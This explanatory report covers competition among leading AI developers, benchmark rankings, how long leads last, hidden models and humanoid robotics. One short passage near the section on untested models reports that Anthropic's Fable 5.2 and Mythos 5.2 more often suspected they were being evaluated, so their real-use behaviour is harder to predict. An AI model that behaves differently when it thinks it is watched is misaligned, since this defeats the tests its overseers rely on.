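# Competition among leading AI developers, and what follows from who reaches advanced AI or robotics first

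## What are AI developers competing to do first?

A small number of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Baidu in China. Journalists and executives usually call this a race, but they seldom mean the same thing by winning. A company may want the top score on a standard test, the most customers, an AI system that can do AI research, an AI system that matches people at most intellectual work, or a robot that can do many kinds of physical work. A company can reach one of these goals first while trailing its rivals on the others.

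### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The parameters start out random. In training, a program gives the model a stretch of text or computer code, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual continuation, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. Repeating this process over an enormous body of text gives the model grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Developers then train it further on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and software repairs, and on human judgements about which replies are helpful or harmful.

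All of this runs on specialised chips in data centres, which provide the computing power that developers call "compute". Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that a training run can last weeks or months, cost many millions of dollars and still fail. It also warns that most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity is in Taiwan, mostly at one manufacturer, TSMC. By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. It will use part of that capacity to answer customers' requests rather than train new models. Costs keep growing because each new model needs more data and compute than the last, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

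Researchers decide what data to use, how to design the model and which experiments should get the chips. Few people have done this work at the largest scale, so companies hire them away from each other. In 2025 dozens of leading OpenAI researchers left for Meta or for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

The main developers are these:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the most widely used AI assistant, and the GPT models behind it.
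- Google develops the Gemini models through its laboratory Google DeepMind and puts them into its search engine, its phones and its office software.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models and earns nearly all its revenue from them, with no older business to fall back on.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models and can pay for them out of advertising.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and offers it through the social network X.
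- Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Baidu are among the leading Chinese developers. Several of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though Alibaba keeps the parameters of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, to itself.

New models arrive quickly. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released flagships between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The companies also depend on one another more than the word "race" suggests. Google and Amazon hold shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models. Anthropic also has large contracts with Microsoft and Musk's SpaceX, as Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports.

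### Five meanings of "first"

Companies advertise first place on benchmarks more than any other kind of first place. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score many models, and the leader varies from one benchmark to another. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But Anthropic's own results put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked Astra first on their own benchmark but judged it poor at software engineering.

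Developers are also competing for the largest market, where Anthropic was far behind in September 2026, two months before it topped a leading capability index. ChatGPT received 56.4% of the world's web visits to AI assistants that month, Gemini 25.0% and Claude 9.6%, according to Similarweb figures in Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). These figures understate Claude's use, because Similarweb counts only visits through a browser and many of Claude's customers reach it through programming tools. The ranking by spending is different again. On Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money in August 2026, although open models processed more than half of the text.

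Companies' own user counts are no easier to compare. OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Google claims 1 billion monthly users for the Gemini app, and Dutchcowboys' *Gemini heeft meer dan 1 miljard gebruikers* points out the difference in period. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once a month, most of whom a weekly count would miss.

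An automated AI researcher would be a system that does the work of a developer's own research staff. It would propose an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the result and choose what to try next. A company that had one could set it to work on the next model, which might then be a better researcher and help build a better model in turn. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that "closing the loop" in this way is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). By Anthropic's own count, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. That is a long way towards automated programming, but a person may still have decided what the code should do.

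Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, but definitions differ. One company might apply the term to a system that equals an average office worker, and another only to a system that equals the best specialists in every field. Developers could reach those two milestones years apart.

A general-purpose robot would do many physical jobs, including in places its makers had not prepared for it. Ordinary factory robots repeat one programmed movement. Newer ones use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is useful, but it is still one job in one kind of place. Only some of the companies leading in robotics also lead in language models, though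 the fields have begun to overlap. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built robot-control systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot.

### Which of these has a finish line?

Everyone can see who leads on a benchmark, but that lead can be lost, unlike a win in a footrace. Through 2025 the large developers often took the lead with a new release and lost it to a rival's next one, as SlashGear's *Is OpenAI Falling Behind In The Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Race'?* describes. Market share also shifts, though more slowly. ChatGPT's share of visits fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% eleven months later, even though the number of visits rose during 2026.

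AGI sounds more like a finish line, and OpenAI's founders once treated it as one. Musk, who helped found the company and later sued it, testified in April 2026 that they had discussed a profit-making arm that would cease to exist once AGI was "figured out", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Someone would have had to decide when AGI had been reached, and that difficulty remains. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* observed in October 2026 that none of those four laboratories had defined "winning" in a filing. One company's AGI also would not prevent another from building its own a few months later.

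The automated researcher comes closest to a finish line, because reaching it could change how fast a company moves afterwards. Neither a benchmark record nor a gain in users does that directly. There would probably be no clear moment of arrival, since a company moves gradually from AI that writes code under supervision to AI that runs whole projects. Whether the effect would be strong enough to keep rivals from catching up is disputed, and depends on how much of the work is still limited by access to chips and the time experiments take.

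Building a capable robot would be even less likely to end the competition. Its maker would still have to manufacture it in large numbers, and competitors could buy one and take it apart.

### How the competition began

Google made the early moves. In 2013 it bought Boston Dynamics, a robotics company that had grown out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was known for walking machines. Google sold the company to the Japanese group SoftBank in 2017, and the carmaker Hyundai later took it over. Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis had co-founded in 2010, was more lasting. Google paid roughly $500 million for it in January 2014, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. DeepMind went on to beat the world champion at the board game Go and to predict the shapes of proteins.

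Concern about this concentration of talent helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from court records, is better evidence of motive than anything the two men said later, because it predates both the company and their quarrel. Musk gave a consistent account in testimony eleven years later, saying that in 2015 Google had the money, the computers and the talent, and that there was "no counterbalance". OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit in December 2015.

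The founders soon changed their minds about what competing required. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and a leading researcher there, told Musk that ideas from top people mattered more than large clusters of chips. By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, had about 100,000 graphics chips. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. Sutskever then thought that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI, a little over one per cent of what Anthropic has since committed.

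The founders' dispute came to centre on both money and control. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that his terms could leave him with absolute power over AGI. They reminded him that he feared the same of Hassabis, and that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". In January 2018 Musk said the laboratory was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and he resigned as co-chair the next month. That December he put its chance of staying relevant at zero unless it changed course and found billions of dollars a year. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in March 2019 to raise that money, and Musk started xAI in 2023. OpenAI (2024) selected and published the 2017 and 2018 messages while fighting Musk in court, so the selection may favour its account of who wanted which company structure. However, both sides expressed fear of Google throughout the messages.

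Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had both worked at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with five others in 2021. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, has a legal duty to weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

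Until late 2022 most observers still considered Google the leader in AI research. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that the alarm was about search, because a chatbot that answered questions in plain sentences might replace the list of links on which Google's business rested. Google was already developing its own chatbot. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company would probably have launched it a few months later, and that it "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out. Google's first Gemini model, released in December 2023, drew complaints about inaccurate images and text, and the company admitted that it had "missed the mark".

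Three years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI was in turn alarmed by its rivals. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. On 1 December Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared his own "code red" in a memo to staff. He called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Fortune (2025) adds that some of these projects were meant to bring in the revenue OpenAI needed to break even by 2030. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December.

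Altman did this while ChatGPT still had more visits than all its competitors combined. But on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first and ChatGPT eighth. He seems to have thought that losing the technical lead could mean losing customers, and he was partly right, as Gemini's share of visits rose from 13.6% to 25.0% the following year. This was partly due to better models, but Google could also put Gemini in front of the billions of people who already used its products.

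Both alarms are examples of race dynamics, in which each developer's speed and caution respond to those of its rivals. A release by one company changes what another works on, and the second company's response then puts pressure on the first. The two episodes are good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about caution, because the delayed projects named in the reports on OpenAI were products, not safety tests. Developers have nonetheless worried from early on that competition could reduce caution. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race", and that it did not matter who won if everyone died. In a 2026 warning quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, Anthropic told investors that its own precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits.

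## Which company leads in AI models, and for how long?

In late November 2026, Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on general release, Claude Fable 5.2, with OpenAI second and Google third. Google had claimed first place less than a month earlier, and its best model had ranked tenth in early September. Analysts measure a developer's lead over the next one either in points on a scale or in months since the leader first reached the follower's current score. By either measure, leads among the top companies have been small and short, and some depend on which test is used.

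### How testers turn many benchmarks into one score

Companies and journalists mostly cite two overall rankings. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The ECI draws on several dozen benchmarks, but few models have been tested on all of them, and a plain average would overrate a model that had not been tested on the hard ones. Epoch AI therefore estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. A model should score near zero on a benchmark whose difficulty is far above its capability, and near 100% on one whose difficulty is far below it.

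The resulting scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so one point represents a little under a month of progress.

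Each score also has a margin of error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on 31 March 2025 with 144.6 points (range 142.6 to 147.3). OpenAI's o3 beat it 16 days later with 147.1 (range 145.3 to 148.5). The ranges overlap, so o3 was probably, but not certainly, the more capable model.

The other ranking comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the tests itself. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index combines nine tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the total. AA-Briefcase, one of the most heavily weighted tests at 15%, simulates office projects lasting several weeks. The model gets thousands of source files and no internet access, and has up to 500 steps to produce the documents a client has asked for. Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google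 together to grade the work, because a model may give higher scores to others from its own family. FrontierCode 2.0, also worth 15%, tests models on changes to real open-source programs and gives no points for a change that fails any essential check.

The index mainly tests models on English text. Artificial Analysis measures speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, so a developer that is strong in one of those gets little or no credit for it in the overall ranking.

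### Why the order changes from test to test

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of work. Mistral Large 4, from the French developer Mistral, scored 26.0 overall on version 5.0 of the index, but 40.6 in knowledge work and only 13.0 in science, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka. The differences are smaller among the leaders, but still large enough for each company to find tests that it wins. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0, against 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*. Eight days later, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in many steps, at 5% of the cost. Google claims first place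 for Carbon on three outside benchmarks, including the coding test CursorBench 4.0, according to India TV News' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon rolls out to developers and AI Ultra subscribers*.

Rival models' scores on the same benchmark sometimes come from different tests. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, each laboratory's scores come from a different set of tasks, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

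A model's score also depends on the harness, the program that presents the test to the model, passes its actions back and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called Provider Adapter, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, explains that Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. This lets the model build on what it has already worked out. The higher score fairly measures what a customer with the same software could get, but only the standard harness tests every company's model in the same way.

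Testers must also decide how long to let a model think. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 57 points at its maximum effort setting, where it takes 19 minutes per task, and 43 at its lowest, where it takes about three minutes.

Anthropic's safeguards also make its models harder to evaluate. When a request to Claude Fable 5 triggered a safety filter, a tester could count the refusal as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 answered in roughly 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests, so the score for Fable 5 partly measured the older model. Such a score suits a customer who wants to know how the product will perform, but not someone trying to judge how far Anthropic's research has advanced.

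Finally, the indices change. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, because the new tests were harder. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first ranked it on 1 September 2026. Within days its score was 53 on version 4.3, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* puts it at 50 after another update.

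Updates to an index can also change the order of the models. At its launch on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra was level with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on the index and behind Fable 5.1, as Willison noted. Later versions of the index included GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, on which Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 33.2% and Fable 5.1 26.2%. Artificial Analysis announced that Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place on version 4.3, six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI gained a share of the lead without releasing anything new. The ECI could shift in the same way, since Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 more in July, seven of which also feed into the ECI.

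### The leading models in late 2026

Release dates also need care, because a company may announce a model before most people can use it. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October but at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity companies. It opened the model to the public on 10 November, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Sources differ on which date they give, and the choice affects who led. When Google announced Carbon, it said the model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index with 59 points, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. That lead ended when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day before the public could use Carbon.

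The table shows leading models as of 20 November 2026 and their prices from 1 December. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, the chunks of text that developers charge for.

| Model | Developer | General release | Artificial Analysis index | Who gives the figure | Price, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 1st, 65 | PYMNTS | 8 / 40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | 2nd | Artificial Analysis | 8 / 40 |
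| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November | 3rd, 61 | Google's own figure, in TecAdmin | 3 / 15 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | 59 (in October) | Google's own figure, in PYMNTS | 4 / 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | 57 | Artificial Analysis | 10 / 50 |

Only four points separate first place from third. GPT-6 Astra gains five points when a tester moves it from medium effort to maximum, so the gap between Anthropic and Google is about as large as the effect of changing one setting. The companies also don't recommend their top models for everything. Google still considers the less advanced Gemini 4 Argon the better choice for most software engineering, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks, although Fable 5.2 beat it on nearly every test the company ran, according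 to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

### How long leads last

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the ECI for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months. From February 2024 until June 2026, the top position changed 17 times and the median stay was about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At the usual rate of progress, models gain about two points on the ECI in seven weeks, which is less than the margin of error on many single scores.

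These figures measure how long each model stays in front. A company can lead for longer than seven weeks by beating its own model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when o3-pro took the record from o3. The figures still show how soon somebody improves on each model.

The companies also release models much more often than they used to. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after eleven. TecAdmin counted eight model releases in ten days in November 2026. Frequent releases shorten leads almost automatically. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks will sometimes be first only because its model is the newest, and an equally good rival halfway through its own cycle will seem to have fallen behind.

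### Google's fall and return

Google's position changed more than any other large developer's in the year to November 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, which prompted Sam Altman's "code red" in December 2025, scored about 154 on the ECI, four points above GPT-5, according to Epoch AI. Altman said soon afterwards that the model had affected OpenAI's internal metrics "less than feared", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’*. GPT-5.2 then moved two points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. Google regained first place early in 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, priced the same as its predecessor, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the model's lead at launch at four points.

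Google then stopped releasing flagship models. Sundar Pichai had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. It was still unreleased in September, and Google eventually shelved it, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (2026). In the meantime the company released four Flash models, built for speed and low cost, in 106 days. In August FutureSearch found Google's best models about 15 points behind the leaders. By early September Google's highest-ranked model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was in tenth place. Fortune (2026) reported that many people in the industry doubted Google could still catch up. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted "gemini who?" just after releasing a model that beat all of Google's.

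The newsletter writer Alberto argued that summer, in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*, that Google had withdrawn from the race rather than lost it. In his account, OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI systems that write code to automate AI research and so lead to AGI, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks this is at best a detour. Hassabis is betting on world models, which learn to simulate how the physical world behaves instead of only predicting the next piece of text. Google can afford that bet because its existing business can subsidise AI for years. Alberto calls his account "informed speculation" and concedes that Google will not confirm it.

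The argument fits what was visible in July, when several well-known researchers had left Google and its releases were slower than its rivals', but it fits what Google did next less well. *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* (Lundy) reports that Google had already mentioned Gemini 4 in its second-quarter results, when the model was in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. That suggests a simpler explanation, that Google gave up on a disappointing generation and put its effort into the next. Gemini 4 Carbon also competes directly on coding. Through Google's programming software, it can split a job among AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) and coordinate their work.

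Alberto may still be right about what Hassabis believes, since a company of Google's size can sell coding agents and pursue world models at the same time. But Alberto also argued that a developer left out of the early stage of automated research would no longer be able to compete, and by November Google was four points behind the leader.

### What keeps each company near the front

Google could fall behind for most of a year and catch up partly because it pays for its own research and builds much of its own equipment. It designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and runs its own data centres. Its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of nearly $120 billion in the second quarter of 2026, Lundy reports. Alphabet planned capital spending of $195–205 billion for the year on long-lived assets such as data centres, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI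 infrastructure spending yet again* (2026).

Anthropic instead gets its computing power through contracts, some of them with Google. Its commitments of about $895 billion exceed Alphabet's budget for one year, but they are not an annual figure, so the two aren't directly comparable. The contracts give Anthropic access to computing power on a scale that few companies could build themselves. They also make Anthropic dependent on a rival being willing to supply it, and on its own revenue growing fast enough to pay.

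During 2025, OpenAI announced a video generator, a web browser, a device and shopping features for ChatGPT, while employees described mixed-up teams and unstable allocation of computing power. According to Alberto, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, told staff in March 2026 that Anthropic's success with business customers was "a wake-up call" and cancelled the "side quests". He sees the change as an attempt to free computing power for automated AI research, while most analysts saw a response to Anthropic's revenue. The two motives are hard to separate because coding agents help both to automate research and to compete for business customers.

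Meta's advertising income did not prevent the failure of Llama 4 in 2025. Meta rebuilt its research staff in a new laboratory under Wang, and by September 2026 its Muse Spark 1.3 was five points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. At the start of that month, Grok 4.6, from Musk's xAI, was also five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers can move between companies much faster than data centres can. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2026 to work on using Claude to improve the pre-training of later Claude models. Researchers who change employers take some knowledge of what works with them, which may be one reason the leading models stay close in capability.

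These cases suggest that money and chips better explain which companies can keep competing than which one leads. Google had both throughout the summer of 2026 but ranked tenth.

### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, a gain of eight points would normally take nearly seven months. The lag can be shorter than that because the best score rises in jumps. Just after a large jump, a follower can be many points behind the leaders and still match their best score from a few months earlier.

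On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the strongest open-weight models were GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 Flash came third among open-weight models with a score of 42, compared with 53 for the overall leaders. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored 40 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36. All five models are Chinese, so Epoch AI's four-month estimate is also a rough estimate of how far Chinese developers are behind American ones.

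That estimate is becoming less reliable as Chinese companies keep some of their best models closed. A count of open-weight models leaves out Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max, so the actual Chinese lag may be shorter than four months. Even an open model can start out closed. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and planned to make it free to download only in early November. For many customers, the lag matters less than the price. Qwen4-Max costs $4.50 per million output tokens, about a ninth of the price of Fable 5.2.

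### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public rankings cover only the models that companies let outsiders use. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without its blocks on high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. Independent testers could not evaluate the earlier Mythos 5 for the same reason. OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), so public rankings could not include that model either.

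Developers also use models internally before they release them. Anthropic had an earlier research version of Claude rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. That took 11 days, and a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents later did it in 30 hours. In November a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computing and credited an unreleased Anthropic model. Anthropic would not say whether the model was Fable 5.2, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*.

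A ranking of companies by their public models can be wrong as well as out of date, because companies hold models back for different lengths of time. Google gave Carbon to selected companies 13 days before everyone else, while OpenAI withheld a flagship model altogether. A company that seems two months behind may have a better unreleased model than its rivals, or it may just as easily be further behind than it seems. A hidden lead matters most for automated AI research, because a developer can use a model for that without ever selling it.

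Even a released model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often suspected they were being evaluated than any of its other recent models did, and that this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

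## Which company leads in robotics?

AgiBot, a company in Shanghai, shipped more humanoid robots than any other maker in the first half of 2026. A humanoid has roughly human proportions, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Google DeepMind runs its software on other companies' humanoids and has some of the strongest published results for controlling them. A company can lead in shipments but not in control software, or the reverse, and leading in either does not mean that its robots do the most useful work.

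### What a general-purpose robot needs

A general-purpose robot needs a body that can reach the places where people work. It must carry its own motors, sensors and battery, and a walking robot must also keep its balance while its arms move. Hands are harder to build than arms because they need many small joints in very little space. Many robots use a simpler gripper, with two flat fingers that close on an object. A gripper can lift a box or a cup but is bad at tying knots. Apollo 2, a humanoid from the robot maker Apptronik, can use a five-fingered hand called SharpaWave with 22 degrees of freedom, meaning its joints can move in 22 independent ways.

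The robot also needs a control model to decide how its joints should move. Developers often train one by demonstration. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The model learns to predict the next movement from the images, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. These recordings are scarce. Developers of language models could start with the text of the internet, but nobody had a comparable store of robot movements, and recording a demonstration takes a person and a robot at least as long as the task itself. Developers therefore also use computer simulations and try to reuse recordings from one kind of robot to train another.

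Finally, someone has to manufacture the robot in large numbers at a price customers will pay. Carmakers and electronics companies have long experience of this, and most AI laboratories have none.

### How Gemini Robotics divides the work

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the company's head of robotics, Parada (2026), describes a system in which two models control a robot. The planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2 (for "embodied reasoning"), uses the instruction and images from the robot's cameras to plan the steps. It passes each step to Gemini Robotics 2, the vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. The planning model then checks whether the step worked, and either goes on to the next one or has the robot correct the mistake.

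In one demonstration, Apollo 2 was told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in the bin. Google's earlier models had controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. A planning model can take a moment to work out which bin is meant, but a walking robot has to correct its balance many times a second and can't wait for a large model to finish reasoning. Parada writes that the system can carry out tasks lasting several minutes and involving hundreds of decisions, but concedes that the robots still need to move faster.

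Google also released a smaller vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, that runs on the robot's own computer without an internet connection. According to Parada, the model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. If other companies can repeat that result, a small robot maker could manage without a huge collection of its own recordings.

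### How often the robots succeed

Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 from Google DeepMind's own charts. The Inspire hand in the table is another robot hand that Google fitted to Apollo, and the Franka Duo is a two-armed robot with grippers.

| Task | Robot and hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object from a shelf | Apollo, Inspire hands | 76.3% |
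| Pick up an object from a table | Apollo, Inspire hands | 68.4% |
| Pick up an object from the floor | Apollo, Inspire hands | 45.7% |
| Unscrew a light bulb | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 92% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 44% |
| Seal a ziplock bag | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 40% |
| Screw in a light bulb | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 36% |
| Use a dustpan | Apollo, SharpaWave hands | 32% |
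| Pick up an object and put it elsewhere | Franka Duo, grippers | 74.2% |

The two light-bulb results show how much depends on details that people hardly notice. A bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread, so the robot only has to grip it and turn. To screw one in, the robot must first find the right angle, and a small error will jam the thread. That probably explains most of the difference between 92% and 36%. Picking things up from the floor is harder than from a table partly because the robot has to crouch or bend without falling over.

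Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that in laboratory tests on more than 200 tasks, the model's success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of earlier versions, depending on the kind of task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a 100% improvement could mean the success rate rose from 40% to 80%.

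Success rates on some individual tasks rose much more. Closing the lid of a toolbox went from 0% to 93%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%, and sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush rose from 0% to 52%. The 0% starting figure for the dustpan task is hard to reconcile with the 32% that Gemini Robotics 2 had scored with a dustpan in July. Google probably used a different version of the task, a different robot or an older model for comparison, so the July and November figures can't be treated as one series. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity" for the new model, but it failed the dustpan task almost half the time, which few adults would do.

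The trial at Mercedes-Benz, which had a 96% success rate, is the best evidence that the model can work outside a laboratory. Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order the cars on the line would need them. The trial took place on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, and Google says the robot filled gaps in the trays without help. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model performed almost as well in the factory as it had in the laboratory.

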